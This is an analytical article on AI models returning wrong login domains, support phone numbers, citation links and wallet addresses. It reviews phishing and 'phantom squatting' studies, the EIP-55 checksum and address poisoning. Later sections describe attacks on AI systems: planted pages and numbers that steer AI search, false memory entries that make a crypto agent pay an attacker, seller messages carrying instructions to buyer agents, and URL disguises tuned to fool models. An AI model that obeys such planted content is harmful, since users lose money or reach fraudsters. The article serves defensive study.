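In July 2025, Rashid reported a test in which Netcraft asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models where to log in to the websites of 50 brands, using simple questions like those of a customer who had lost a bookmark. Over several rounds, the models gave 131 different hostnames on 97 registrable domains. The brands owned 64 of the domains (66%). Another 28 (29%) were unregistered, parked (registered but showing only a placeholder) or otherwise inactive, and five (5%) belonged to unrelated businesses.

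The headline figure of 34% is therefore 33 of 97 domains, although Rashid also applies it to the 131 hostnames. The post warns that more than one in three users could end up at a site the brand doesn't own. SC Media's *Incorrect links output by LLMs could lead to phishing, researchers say* reports that a third of the login links were inaccurate. Neither statement follows from the data, because the test counted each domain once, no matter how often the models named it.

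Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions about one bank. It gives the right domain 990 times and ten different wrong domains once each. Of the 11 distinct domains, 91% are wrong, but only 1% of the answers are. More testing tends to widen this gap, because each new wrong domain adds to the count of distinct domains, while repeats of the right one don't. If a model often repeats the same wrong domain, the percentage of distinct domains that are wrong can instead understate the percentage of wrong answers. Rashid doesn't report how many answers contained a wrong domain, so the test can't show how often a customer would be misled.

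Not all of the 28 inactive domains were available to attackers. Anyone can register an unregistered domain, but a parked one already has an owner. The post doesn't give separate numbers for unregistered and parked domains.

Techlicious, a consumer technology site, pointed out that Netcraft had not said whether it used a live chatbot that could check its links. Netcraft later confirmed that the assistants in the test did not browse the web, so the result is best read as evidence about what models produce from memory. Rashid adds that credit unions, regional banks and mid-sized platforms fared worse than global brands. The post gives no figures, but a gap would be expected if models seldom saw the smaller companies' addresses in training.

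### Phantom domains

A phantom domain is a web domain that a model has invented and that an attacker has registered or could register. The largest study of them is *Phantom Squatting*, published in June 2026 by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks. Unit 42's software wrote 685,339 questions about 913 brands and put them to two small models released in 2025, each at three levels of randomness. The answers contained 2.1 million distinct URLs.

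Threat databases flagged 13,229 of these URLs (0.61%) as malicious, about two-thirds of them for malware. Far more, 809,455 (37%), did not lead to a working page. Nearly half of these were invented pages on real domains, and another 39.5% were invented subdomains of real domains. Only 10.8%, or about 87,600 URLs, were on unregistered domains.

Unit 42 reports about 250,000 unregistered domains that attackers could claim, but 87,600 URLs can't contain more than 87,600 registrable domains, because each URL has only one. The report doesn't explain the difference, and its breakdown supports the smaller number.

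The questions also differed from those people ordinarily ask. The software researched each brand's products and services, then wrote questions designed to exploit known weaknesses of language models, such as their tendency to accept a false premise. Two of the three examples in the report's table are about pages that an ordinary customer would not need (a test area for payments and an administrators' dashboard), and the third is about a billing page. Unit 42 filtered out questions that were too similar and ignored answers in which the model gave no URL or said it didn't know.

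This method is reasonable for finding as many risky domains as possible, which was its purpose. But it favors questions that produce errors and leaves out cases where the model correctly declined to answer, so it gives a poor estimate of how often a chatbot misleads someone. The 0.61% is also a share of distinct URLs, so it has the same weakness as Netcraft's 34%.

The comparisons between settings are more useful because both models received the same questions. At the lowest randomness setting, 34.6% of URLs led nowhere, compared with 32.5% at the middle setting and 43.1% at the highest. As with package names, lowering the randomness does not stop a model from inventing URLs.

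The overall rate of dead URLs was a poor guide to the risk of squatting. One model had a rate of 44.6% and the other 27.5%. But a fifth of the second model's dead URLs were on unregistered domains, which attackers could register. These made up roughly 5.5% of all the URLs it produced, compared with roughly 3% for the first model.

Netcraft sells services that detect and take down fraudulent sites, and Palo Alto Networks lists its own filtering products in the study. These commercial interests don't make their counts wrong, but they are a reason to be careful with claims such as "one in three users" or 250,000 available domains, which go beyond the underlying data.

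### Where the attackers got their names

Unit 42 monitored the unregistered domains for new registrations. On March 8, 2026, its two models produced 13 URLs on a domain resembling that of a national postal service's online marketplace. They did so at every level of randomness. Twenty-three days later, on March 31, an attacker registered the domain and put up a copy of the marketplace that collected payment details and identity documents.

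In another case, on February 18, 2026, models produced a domain that resembled a postal service's. An attacker registered it 51 days later, on April 10, and used it to distribute a malicious Android app.

In the marketplace case, the attacker had left a copy of the phishing software on the server, including a project folder from an AI coding assistant. Session logs showed that the attacker had used the assistant to copy real shop pages and build the software behind the site. Unit 42 concludes that the attacker and the researchers both arrived at the domain through a model's prediction.

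The published evidence shows that an AI tool helped build the site, but not that the tool suggested the domain. The attacker could have thought of the name unaided, as criminals did for decades before chatbots, and an address meant to pass for a known brand has to be plausible to people as well as to models.

In a similar case involving a bank in the United Arab Emirates, an attacker registered a domain on April 1, 2025, and Unit 42's system generated the same domain 11 months later. Unit 42's report treats this as confirmation that models predictably invent such names. The match fits equally well with the simpler explanation that a person and a model can both think of an obvious name.

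Unit 42 also argues that the models must have invented the domains, not learned them, because both models came out before attackers registered the domains. This argument holds for the two postal cases but not for the UAE bank, whose fake domain was already registered when the second model came out in June 2025. In a case involving a European bank, the domain had existed before and was re-registered, so the models could have seen it in old text.

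The study describes six cases. It doesn't report the total number of watch-list domains that people registered. It also doesn't report how many domains attackers registered that were equally plausible but that no model had produced. Criminals routinely register domains that imitate well-known brands, and a list this long would include some of them by chance. Churilov's count of registered package names lacked the same baseline.

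Unit 42 reports no chat log in which a model suggested a domain to an attacker, and no record of victims arriving from a chatbot. However, an entry in the OECD's incident database, *AI-Hallucinated Domains Enable New Cyberattacks via Phantom Squatting*, treats the study as evidence that the models' errors have already contributed directly to harm. The entry is marked as AI-generated and not an official OECD view.

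The watch list can be useful whatever the attackers' source was. In five of the six cases, the domain was on the list 23 to 51 days before it was registered. A blocklist would have had no entry for a new domain, and Unit 42 observed attackers putting up malicious content within hours of registration.

### Phishing pages that come from search

In response to Netcraft's test, Nicole Carignan of the security company Darktrace suggested to SC Media that a model should give only addresses it can trace to a source. This should remove most invented domains, but the answer then depends on what the search finds.

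Rashid describes a case in which someone asked Perplexity, an AI search engine, for the Wells Fargo login page and mentioned that their bookmark wasn't working. The first link led to an imitation of the bank's site, and the real one appeared further down. The imitation was on Google Sites, a free service for publishing web pages, so its registrable domain was google.com. It would have passed an existence check. A blocklist of whole domains could have stopped it only by blocking all of google.com, so the list would have needed an entry for that exact page.

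This was a single example, as Techlicious noted, and it didn't show how common such answers were. Netcraft's *Threat Actors are Finding Their Way into Your AI Summaries* (2026) reports a later test of 2,905 answers from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity to questions about the login pages of several large banks and retailers. Malicious links appeared in 1.7% of the answers, or about 49, and made up 0.28% of the 20,706 links. Perplexity returned the largest number of malicious links. The first link in one Copilot answer was again a fake Wells Fargo login page.

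The 1.7% is a share of answers, so it is far more informative about users than the 34% from 2025. It still isn't the share of users who would be harmed, because an answer had about seven links on average and a customer might well click on a genuine one. The test also covered big brands, and results may be worse for smaller ones.

Netcraft's first test used models without web access, and its second used search products. That is enough to explain why the first found invented domains and the second found live phishing pages, though Netcraft presents the difference as a shift over time. The company predicts that attackers will increasingly write pages for AI search to find instead of registering domains that models might invent. That seems likely, because attackers whose phishing pages appear in search don't have to guess a model's mistakes and can reach users of several products at once.

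Earlier research had found much higher rates, mainly because its queries were designed to turn up malicious sites. In *The Rising Threat to Emerging AI-Powered Search Engines*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2025) picked 100 malicious sites that were still online from existing databases. GPT-4o reduced each site's text to five keywords, which the researchers entered into seven AI search products. A malicious site appeared somewhere in 47% of the responses, and 34% cited one in the answer itself. Some of those answers included a warning or pointed to the official site.

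The researchers then had GPT-4o turn the keywords into full questions of the kind people type. The table shows how many of 100 answers cited a malicious site and did neither of these things:

| Product | Keywords | Full questions |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Search | 12 | 5 |
| Copilot | 14 | 11 |
| Doubao | 10 | 18 |
| Perplexity Pro | 26 | 18 |
| TextCortex | 34 | 29 |
| Kimi | 32 | 40 |
| Grok | 41 | 44 |

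Luo and colleagues conclude that full questions are generally safer, and for most products full questions did produce more answers with no malicious site. But on the more serious measure in the table, four products improved and three got worse, and the total fell only from 169 to 165 of 700.

Because every query came from a malicious site, these rates are a poor guide to everyday searches, much like the rates for scam links in generated code. The researchers also removed sites where an attacker had put a page on an otherwise harmless domain, so the test didn't cover attacks like the fake Wells Fargo page on Google Sites.

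Luo and colleagues also built two websites about an invented subject, an "official" one and a later imitation that claimed to be official. When they asked Perplexity about the subject using eight models, every model accepted the imitation as the real site and warned against the original. Impersonating a major bank would be harder, because models could consult other coverage of the bank, and the invented subject had none. The experiment is fairly realistic for a new company with a single website.

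In a September 2026 test by Podqi, a company that protects brands against counterfeits, about 9% of the chatbots' answers included a risky site. According to Antipov, the rate rose to 16% for questions about regional shops and international delivery. The chatbots sometimes invented regional shops for brands that had none, and Perplexity called an unrelated site the official shop of the clothing brand Stüssy and vouched for its goods. Answers about well-known brands included risky sites about half as often as answers about smaller ones.

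Podqi's count includes answers that warned the shopper. It also includes abandoned domains, which may be harmless now but which a fraudster could acquire later. The overall rate fell from 12% to 7% between two rounds in the same month. The drop could reflect changes to the products or ordinary variation, and it is large enough that a single round of such a test deserves limited trust. Podqi had no data on how many people clicked or lost money.

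Sometimes no correct address exists. The British shoe retailer Russell & Bromley went into administration in January 2026. Its new owner, Next, absorbed it, and the brand no longer has an official website. Futurism reports that ChatGPT, when asked for the brand's popular bags, recommended a fraudulent copy of the old shop. A better search wouldn't have found a real site, so the useful answer was that the shop had closed.

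### Dead and invented links in citations

Chatbots also give links as evidence for what they write. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) checked whether such links work. They called a dead link hallucinated if the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages, had no copy of the page, and stale if it had one, meaning that the page had once existed.

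They compared ten systems on a set of 100 research questions. These are six of them:

| System | Links | Dead | Dead with no archived copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 7.8% | 3.0% |
| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4% | 5.4% |
| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% |

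The last column suggests where a system's links come from. Most of the dead links from OpenAI's deep research agent had once worked, so it may have taken them from a slightly outdated search index. None of the dead links from GPT-4.1 or GPT-4o had an archived copy, so those models may have invented them even though they could search.

Rao and colleagues report that deep research agents, which run many searches and write long reports, invent links more often than models that search once (10.7% compared with 4.8%). But they tested only two such agents, and Gemini's supplied nearly three-quarters of the links. OpenAI's agent had a lower rate than six of the eight simpler systems, so the difference may be due more to Gemini's design than to deep research.

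In a larger test with 2,177 questions from experts in 32 fields, 8.5% of GPT-5.1's links were dead, compared with 9.4% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's and 4.2% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Claude's rate reached 17.4% for healthcare questions. All three companies have since released newer models.

The archive is incomplete, so a real page that it never saved would count as "hallucinated" once it disappeared. This pushes the estimates up, although Rao and colleagues call them a lower bound, partly because they did not count pages that blocked their software.

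Attackers probably can't exploit most of these links. The citation study counted full URLs, and an invented page on a journal's real domain wastes a reader's time but doesn't give an attacker a domain to register. In Unit 42's data, about nine in ten dead URLs were on domains that already had an owner. The citation study doesn't report the equivalent figure for its links.

Dead links are also easier to fix than links to the wrong owner's site. Rao and colleagues gave three models a tool that tests each link and told them to correct their answers. The share of dead links, which had ranged from 4.9% to 16.0% across the models, fell below 1%. A smaller model, gpt-5-nano, used the tool but kept proposing links that the tool had flagged, and 7.5% of its final links were still dead. The tool checks only whether a page responds, so it would have classed the fake Wells Fargo page as live.

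## Phone numbers and wallet addresses

Phone numbers and wallet addresses reveal even less about who holds them than web addresses do. A phone number shows at most a region or that the call is free, and a wallet address shows little more than which blockchains can use it. The public can't normally look up the holder of either, so the best check is usually to find the same number or address somewhere that the intended recipient controls.

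Someone who sends money to a wrong wallet address has already paid when the mistake is made. When someone calls a wrong phone number, a fraudster who answers still has to persuade them to pay, and a bank or card company may then stop or reverse the payment.

### Fake support numbers in Google's AI Overviews

In 2025, Alex Rivlin, who runs a real estate company, wanted to book a shuttle to a Royal Caribbean cruise ship. He couldn't find a phone number in the cruise company's app, so he searched Google and called a number from an AI Overview, one of the AI-written summaries that Google shows with some search results. The Washington Post's *Google's AI pointed him to a customer service number* (2025) reports that the person who answered knew the prices and pickup points for the shuttles in Venice and explained the fees persuasively. Rivlin agreed to pay $768 and gave his card details. Two bogus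 charges appeared the next day, and he canceled the card and got them reversed.

The Post's reporter found that Google and ChatGPT also gave the same number for Disney's cruises and for Princess, another cruise line. A number given for three competing companies probably belongs to none of them, but a traveler who asks about one company has no reason to look up the others.

A second case from 2025 is less well documented. Android Central's *Google's AI Overviews led users astray* retells a Reddit user's post about a friend who had searched for the support number of Swiggy, an Indian delivery service, after an order went missing. The person who answered asked the friend to share their screen and accept a payment request. Swiggy's grocery service, Instamart, had no support number, only a chat, so any number in the answer would have been wrong. Android Authority's *Think twice about using numbers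 supplied by Google's AI Overviews* (2025) collects similar posts about Southwest and British Airways.

The victims often had trouble reaching the real company first. Couch-Friedman (2026), in *Travel scammers are tricking Google's AI bots with fake search results*, describes Marcia Hannon, who needed to change flights on Swiss International Air Lines for six travelers in their 70s and 80s. She first called the number on their tickets, which is normally good practice, but it was out of date and had been disconnected. She then tried the airline's chat, where 47 people were ahead of her. After more than an hour with no movement, she called a number that Google displayed. A supposed agent emailed her an authorization form with the airline's logo, she signed it, and an unrelated online marketplace charged her card $4,500. American Express had already flagged the charge as suspicious and stopped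 it.

This fraud is older than AI summaries. NPR (2017) found that a number at the top of Google's results for Facebook customer service led callers to a scam. But search results at least show the number next to the name of the site it came from, while a summary can make it look like Google's own answer.

### Meta AI's confirmation of a scam number

In the best-known chatbot case, the user supplied the number himself. In 2024, Dave Gaudreau, a former Manitoba legislator, wanted help moving his Facebook app to a new phone. He found a support number through a search, suspected a scam, and asked Meta AI, the chatbot in Facebook's Messenger app, whether it was a Facebook help line. *Man caught in scam after AI told him fake Facebook customer support* (Willison, 2024) quotes the reply, which called the number "indeed a legitimate Facebook support number" and added that Meta lists it as a contact.

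Meta offers its users no phone support. heise online's *Meta AI directs Facebook users to fraudsters* reports that when Gaudreau called, the person who answered got him to install another app. The thieves then used his PayPal account to buy a $500 Apple gift card. They also tried to buy Bitcoin with his credit card, but the bank blocked the purchase. PayPal refunded the $500. Meta said its chatbot can sometimes provide incorrect information. The Winnipeg police opened an investigation, according to CBC's *Winnipeg man caught in scam after AI told him fake Facebook customer* (2024).

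Gaudreau had been more careful than most people. He asked for a second opinion from a product with the company's name on it. Willison thinks disclaimers can't prevent this kind of misunderstanding when a company puts its name on a chatbot.

Willison also calls the reply a total hallucination. The claim that Meta lists the number was false, but the link between the number and Facebook may not have come from the model. Gaudreau had found the number through a search, so some web page probably presented it as Facebook support, and the model could have gotten that from its training text or from a search. It could also have repeated the suggestion in his question. Nothing published about the case shows which of these happened. A lookup in Meta's own records would have shown that the number wasn't there.

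### Planted numbers and invented ones

Most reported fake support numbers seem to come from text that fraudsters planted on the web. They post a number they control next to a company's name on review sites and message boards, and search systems may treat the repetition as a sign that the number is right. Couch-Friedman says fraudsters also break into the websites of universities, charities and government bodies to publish pages there.

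Globes' *Israeli experts uncover AI scam as tech giants deny liability* (2026) reports that three security researchers detected active campaigns aimed at 374 well-known brands, mainly airlines, travel platforms and banks, with thousands of new posts a day. The 374 are brands the fraudsters targeted, whether or not a chatbot repeated a planted number for them. The call centers in this study offered to do what the caller wanted, such as canceling a flight, but charged far more than the official price, so some victims may never find out that they called the wrong company.

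Whether a product finds a planted number by search or its model memorized it in training affects how easily anyone can fix the error. Security Boulevard's *AI Overviews Rife With Scam Phone Numbers* quotes David Brumley of the security company Bugcrowd, who says that AI can't unlearn bad data, which is a real concern for memorized numbers. But in tests described by Gizmodo, the security company Aurascape found that the products had retrieved the fake numbers from the web when asked and that the models themselves were not corrupted. An answer retrieved this way can change once the page is gone. The user who reported the British Airways number said that Google's result was fixed three months later. OpenAI told the Post that many of the pages behind the cruise number seemed to have disappeared, and that ChatGPT takes time to catch up.

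A chatbot can also give a genuine number that belongs to the wrong company. Secret Lab, a small firm that banks with the Commonwealth Bank of Australia (CBA), describes a case in an angry account titled *CBA has been naughty, and too reliant on their AI boyfriend*. The firm says bank staff looked up a company's phone number in ChatGPT for another customer and passed on the number of a Secret Lab director. The customer seems to have wanted a company that makes chairs, which Secret Lab does not. This is only Secret Lab's version of events, but if it is accurate, the customer received a chatbot's mistake from a bank employee and had little reason to doubt it.

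Clear cases of invention are harder to find, because nobody can tell from the answer alone where a wrong number came from. The best candidate is the case of a 39-year-old Spanish engineer, identified only as Fernando, which *El País* published in November 2026 and Radar Digital summarized in *Gemini and ChatGPT disclose engineer's personal phone number*. Between August and October, Fernando received at least eight calls and messages meant for unrelated businesses. One woman wanted a refund from an online pharmacy and sent him a screenshot in which Gemini Flash gave his number as the pharmacy's. Others asked about a laser treatment, a used bicycle and a delivery of mangoes. Where anyone could trace the source, it was usually Gemini Flash and in one case ChatGPT.

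A fraudster would gain nothing by planting a stranger's number, so the models either took it from old data or invented it. Fernando has had the line only since 2021 and suspects that a company held it before him. Linda Petrini, an AI safety researcher, thinks the number may have appeared on commercial pages that ended up in the models' data. José Hernández-Orallo, a professor at the Polytechnic University of Valencia, suggests that the models may have invented it, because the digits they produce are not perfectly random and some combinations recur. Google also called it a possible hallucination.

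The variety of businesses suggests that the number was invented, since a previous owner of the line is unlikely to have been a pharmacy, a clinic and a mango seller. A Google search for the number also found nothing. But ChatGPT gave the number too, and two companies' models are more likely to give the same number if it appeared in sources they share, so it remains unclear whether the number was invented. Unlike in a scam, nobody lost money, but Fernando lost some of his privacy, and so did a stranger who sent him details of a health treatment along with her name and photograph.

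### How the companies responded

Google told the Post that AI Overviews and its search results effectively direct people to official contact details for common searches. It said it had "taken action" on several of the numbers the Post had found and was working on improvements for "rarer queries like these". The National CIO Review's *AI Search Summaries Are Being Manipulated by Scammers* reports that in 2026 Google said it was strengthening its spam protections and recommended further searches to confirm a number. Searching again is weak protection against this fraud, because the fraudsters put the same number on many pages.

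The researchers in the Globes article reported their findings to Google and OpenAI. Google replied that misleading AI answers were outside the scope of its program for rewarding reports of security flaws. OpenAI closed the report as not reproducible, since a model's answers vary from one query to the next. They do vary, and Gizmodo could not get one of Aurascape's fake numbers when it tried. But an error that appears in one answer out of 20 still reaches many people when millions ask, and one failed attempt to repeat it is weak evidence of how common it is.

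Lily Ray, a search specialist at the marketing firm Amsive, argues in Security Boulevard that Google should not show AI Overviews for business phone numbers, because it has more reliable sources, such as Google Maps listings. Ray and the analyst Mike Blumenthal made a similar case to the Post. Perplexity has at times declined to give a number. When Gizmodo asked it for Emirates' phone number, it pointed to the airline's website.

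### How often the numbers are wrong

Several companies have tested how often chatbots get business details wrong. Each test in this table compares the chatbots' answers with a trusted record, but the records differ.

| Test | What it covered | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seer Interactive, December 2025 | 178 questions about brands' phone numbers, seven AI products | The brands' customer service pages | 36% of numbers did not match |
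| Same test | Same | The brands' Google Business Profiles | 73% did not match |
| Insites | Details of local businesses | Google Business Profiles | Wrong phone number in 30% of ChatGPT's results and 39% of Perplexity's |
| 365 Retail's report, 2026 | More than 72,000 questions about UK retailers, three products | Each retailer's verified details | About 6% of answers false, counting all kinds of facts |

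The first test comes from Seer Interactive's *AI Models Provide Incorrect Phone Numbers 36% of the Time*. The title overstates the result, because a number missing from a customer service page isn't necessarily wrong. In Seer's example, Google, a chatbot and the hotel group IHG's website gave different numbers that may all reach IHG. The 36% therefore includes scam numbers, dead numbers and an unknown quantity of valid ones.

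Seer also checked whether the numbers appeared on the pages the products cited, and 93% did. This is the best available evidence that products with web search mostly repeat numbers instead of inventing them. If the remaining 7% were all invented and all wrong, and both checks covered the same answers, they would account for only about a fifth of the mismatches. About 59% of the citations led to third-party sites, including GetHuman, a directory of support numbers, so finding the number on the cited page is weak evidence that it belongs to the company.

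Seer's scores for individual products range from 68% for ChatGPT to 89% for Gemini. Even the lowest is above the overall 64% match, so the scores can't be a breakdown of that figure. They must measure something else, and they are a poor basis for ranking the products.

Only 27% of the numbers in Seer's test matched Google's business listings, which Seer attributes to the listings often giving a corporate line. In Insites' *Does ChatGPT hallucinate local businesses?*, about 70% of ChatGPT's results had no phone error when checked against the same listings. A local business probably has only one number, so ChatGPT's answer is more likely to match the listing. The proposal to answer only from Google's vetted listings would keep out most planted numbers, but customers of a large company might reach its head office instead of its support line.

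The UK test is the largest, though it covers addresses and other facts as well as contact details. 365 Retail reports that AI gave at least one false fact about 64% of the retailers, although only one in 16 answers was false. The first figure is much higher because the testers asked many questions about each retailer. Engage Web's *Research finds AI chatbots providing incorrect info on UK retailers* reports that 10% of Perplexity's answers were inaccurate, compared with 5% of Gemini's and 4% of ChatGPT's. In the same article, Chris Donnelly, a co-founder of the company Searchable, says smaller businesses are more vulnerable because fewer sources mention them. WebMax Canada (2026) found that AI usually gets Canadian business facts right, but it tested only 16 businesses.

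Seer sells services that change how brands appear in AI answers, so it benefits when brands worry about those answers. More importantly, none of the published figures separates fraudsters' phone numbers from those that are just old or belong to another department. The share of ordinary requests that end in a call to a scammer is unknown.

### What a checksum catches

Someone can receive money through a wallet address without phoning or persuading the payer, so the payer has to check the address before paying. Many address formats include a checksum, which is extra information computed from the address itself that lets software detect a changed character.

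Ethereum's checksum is defined in EIP-55, a standard from 2016, and it adds no characters to the address. An Ethereum address consists of "0x" followed by 40 hexadecimal characters, which are the digits 0 to 9 and the letters a to f. Capital and small letters mean the same thing, so the standard uses capitalization to store the checksum:

1. The software writes the 40 characters in small letters and puts them through a hash function, a calculation whose result looks random and changes completely if any character of the input changes.
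2. It lines up the address with the first 40 hexadecimal characters of the result.
3. Wherever the address has a letter, the software capitalizes it if the matching character of the hash is 8 or higher (8, 9 or a to f). Digits stay as they are.

An invented fragment of five characters shows the rule:

```
Address:          a  7  c  3  f
Hash:             9  2  4  b  e
With checksum:    A  7  c  3  F
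```

To check an address, the software repeats the calculation and compares the capitals. If the user has mistyped a character, the hash is completely different, and each letter has a one-in-two chance of still having the right case.

The standard gives the chance that a mistyped address passes as 0.0247%, or about one in 4,000. Each of the 40 characters in a random address has a 10/16 chance of being a digit, which always passes, and a 6/16 chance of being a letter, which passes half the time. Each character therefore passes with probability 10/16 + 3/16 = 13/16, and all 40 pass with probability (13/16)^40, which is 0.000247.

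An address written entirely in lowercase has no checksum, and wallet software generally accepts it anyway. The checksum offers protection only when the address mixes uppercase and lowercase letters and the software checks the capitalization.

A checksum can also catch an address that a language model has made up. A model writing an address one token at a time has no practical way to compute the hash unless it runs a program, so the capitals would almost always be wrong. If the model has copied or memorized a thief's address, however, the capitals will be right, because the thief's wallet software computed the checksum in the standard way. The checksum is calculated from the address alone, so it can't show who holds the key or whether anyone does.

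An attacker can register a package name that models keep inventing, but can't claim an invented wallet address, because each address is derived from a secret key. There are 2^160 possible Ethereum addresses, about 1.5 × 10^48, and finding a key for a particular one is far beyond any existing computer. Money sent to an invented address is almost certainly lost to everyone. The realistic way for a thief to profit is to get their own address into the text that a person or model copies from.

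### Lookalike addresses and payments that nobody can reverse

The victims in the phone cases mostly got their money back. Rivlin got his charges reversed, PayPal refunded Gaudreau, and American Express stopped Hannon's payment, though Couch-Friedman warns that such refunds are becoming less frequent. The trader whose ChatGPT script sent a wallet key to scammers had no comparable company to turn to. The issuers of some tokens can freeze them, and an exchange can freeze a customer's account, but they have to act before the thief moves the money. Otherwise the sender has to rely on the recipient to return it. An error rate that a shop could tolerate for card payments may therefore be far too high for wallet payments.

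Fraudsters already exploit people's habit of not reading wallet addresses in full. Many wallet apps shorten an address to its first and last few characters, and people often copy one from their list of past payments. In a fraud known as address poisoning, a thief creates an address that resembles one the victim has paid before and gets it to appear in that list. The victim later copies the lookalike, which passes a checksum test because it is a valid address.

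Tsuchiya, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Blockchain Address Poisoning*, counted 270 million attempts at this fraud over two years on Ethereum and BNB Smart Chain, a similar network. The attempts targeted 17 million victims' addresses. Of these attempts, 6,633 succeeded, about one in 41,000, and caused losses of at least $83.8 million, or roughly $12,600 each on average. The fraud pays because an attempt costs very little and a single theft can bring in millions. In May 2024, one victim sent about $68 million to a lookalike address, though the thief returned most of it after negotiations.

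An agent that copies the wrong entry pays the thief even if it gets every character right. Accurate copying is therefore no protection here, although current models may well compare two long strings more reliably than a tired person does.

### Agents that pay the wrong party

*Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* (Patlan, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) studied ElizaOS, a framework for building cryptocurrency agents. It showed that false entries in an agent's stored history could lead it to send a user's transfer to an attacker's address. The user's request was genuine, and the agent carried it out correctly except for the destination.

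Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) found large differences between models in a simulated market where AI agents buy from other AI agents. Some sellers were malicious and put instructions to the buyer in their messages. Under the strongest of these attacks, agents running GPT-4o and two smaller open models sent all their payments to the malicious sellers, while agents running Claude Sonnet 4 resisted. These models are old now, and newer ones may do better.

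Both studies measured what happens when someone attacks the agent, so they don't show how often an agent making an ordinary payment would make up an address or pick the wrong one from a list.

### Checking the payee's name

Bank account numbers don't show who owns the account either, and for a long time British banks ignored the name a customer typed with a transfer and sent the money to whatever account the digits identified. In 2020 the largest British banks introduced Confirmation of Payee, in which the customer's bank asks the recipient's bank whether the name fits the account before any money moves. The customer then sees that the name matches, nearly matches (usually with the correct name), or doesn't match, or that the bank couldn't check. Banks in the euro area have had to offer a similar service since October 2025.

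This check shows who controls the account, which a checksum cannot do. It works because the recipient's bank knows who holds the account and can answer queries without publishing a directory of its customers.

The results are mixed. SurePay, the company behind the Dutch version, credits it with cutting fraud by 81% and misdirected payments by 67%, but SurePay sells the service. In Britain, victims of fraud who made the transfer themselves lost £455.8 million in 2019, the year before the check began, and £450.7 million in 2024, according to the banks' trade body, UK Finance. The check may still have prevented a good deal of fraud, but its effect can't be isolated from these totals because electronic payments grew over those years and fraudsters changed their methods.

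The effect is limited partly because a fraudster on the phone with the victim can explain a mismatch away, for instance by saying that the account belongs to a partner company. Fraudsters can also give the account's real name from the start, and the check will report a match because it only compares the name with the account and doesn't test whether the holder is honest. Businesses that trade under a different name from the one on their account cause false alarms, and customers learn to click past the warning.

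For the same reason, the check helps a chatbot's user only if the name comes from a more reliable source than the account number does. A customer who enters their electricity company's name with a stranger's account number supplied by the chatbot will see a mismatch, but there will be no mismatch if both the name and the number came from the same fraudulent page.

There is no general way to confirm who holds a wallet address. An exchange knows its customers' names and could confirm them, but if the holder runs the wallet on their own computer, there may be no institution that knows the name.

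## Judging identifiers that the model is given

Models also receive identifiers from other people. A user pastes in a link and asks whether it is safe, an agent finds one in an email, or a documentation page includes an install command. The model will usually copy such a string correctly, but it must also judge whether to trust it, and it can misjudge even when somebody asks it to be careful. Meta AI, for instance, vouched for a scam phone number that a user had asked it about.

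An agent that comes across a link first decides whether to trust the address enough to open it. Once it has the page, it decides what to do with the content, such as whether to type in a password or run a command. It can open a phishing page and still leave without harm, or correctly open a company's real website and then follow a bad instruction there.

### Disguised web addresses

MalURLBench (Kong et al., January 2026) covers only the first decision. Its 61,845 URLs combine real malicious websites with misleading words in the subdomain, path or parameters, which a site's owner can fill in freely. The researchers wrote these words, with help from GPT-4o, for ten everyday situations such as tracking a parcel, looking for a job or checking the weather.

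Each of 12 models received short messages containing these URLs and had to rate the risk. Testing every URL would have taken too long, so the researchers tried 15 disguises on 21 websites in each situation and repeated each test five times. The published rates are therefore based on about 3,150 URLs per model, or 5% of the benchmark.

The average acceptance rate ranged from 32.9% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 99.9% for Mixtral 8x7B. Four of the 12 models accepted more than 90% of the URLs.

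The lower end of that range depends heavily on how the researchers built the test. If a model accepted less than 10% of the URLs in some situation, they had another model analyze the failures and rewrite the disguises, for up to ten rounds, and kept the versions that worked. They did this for six models. Averaging the scores for the ten situations shows how much difference it made:

| Model | Accepted, original disguises | Accepted, after tuning |
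|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 14% | 33% |
| Llama 3 70B | 23% | 36% |
| Qwen-Plus | 30% | 36% |
| GPT-4o | 35% | 38% |
| DeepSeek-Coder | 34% | 42% |
| Llama 3 8B | 47% | 51% |

A patient attacker could tune disguises in the same way, so the second column is a fair measure of what one could achieve against these models. The first column is closer to what a model would face from someone who hadn't practiced on it. The disguises needed no tuning for the other six models, which accepted between 51% and 99.9% of the originals.

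The models are also old, and current ones may do much better. The newest that the paper names by version is DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus, from September 2025. Every URL in the test was malicious, so a model that called everything risky would have scored perfectly. GPT-3.5 Turbo's low acceptance rate could mean that it recognized malicious URLs or just that it rejected most URLs of any kind.

The instructions may have made the task harder than necessary. They told the model to act as a security assessor by applying a personality model and a police interrogation technique to the user's message, and they didn't mention web addresses. In most of the ten situations, the message also described the link as official or trusted. A model asked only to name the domain's owner, or to say that it didn't know, might have done better.

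### Reassuring words and borrowed names

Kong and colleagues divided the disguises into two types. The first puts words in the URL that recommend the site as popular or useful, and the second puts in the name of a well-known website. The models accepted 71.5% of the first type and 60.9% of the second.

The researchers suggest that models can sometimes detect a famous site's name in the wrong part of a URL because their training data included the site's real address. A recommendation contains no famous name that could look out of place.

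In both types, the registrable domain belongs to the attacker. An agent that read the URL by its structure would look only at that domain, so it would have no reason to treat the two types differently. The gap of about 11 points suggests that the models responded to what the words meant. But the researchers did not match the two groups for situation, length or tuning, so some of the gap may have other causes. Both rates were above 60%, which is stronger evidence that the models neglected structure.

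Other results fit this explanation. Acceptance was highest for weather links, at 82.9%, and lower for food delivery and parcels. Kong and colleagues think models are more careful when money or personal details are involved. In a small side test, Llama 3 8B accepted two disguised URLs in 60% and 75% of 20 tries. It accepted two attacks that did not change the URL's structure in only 15% and 20%.

Disguised URLs work because models judge text by its meaning. Content filters miss bad links for the same reason, but with a disguised URL, the attacker writes part of the text that the model judges. The researchers took all their malicious sites from public blocklists, so looking up the domain could have caught URLs that fooled nearly every model.

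### A small filter trained on URLs

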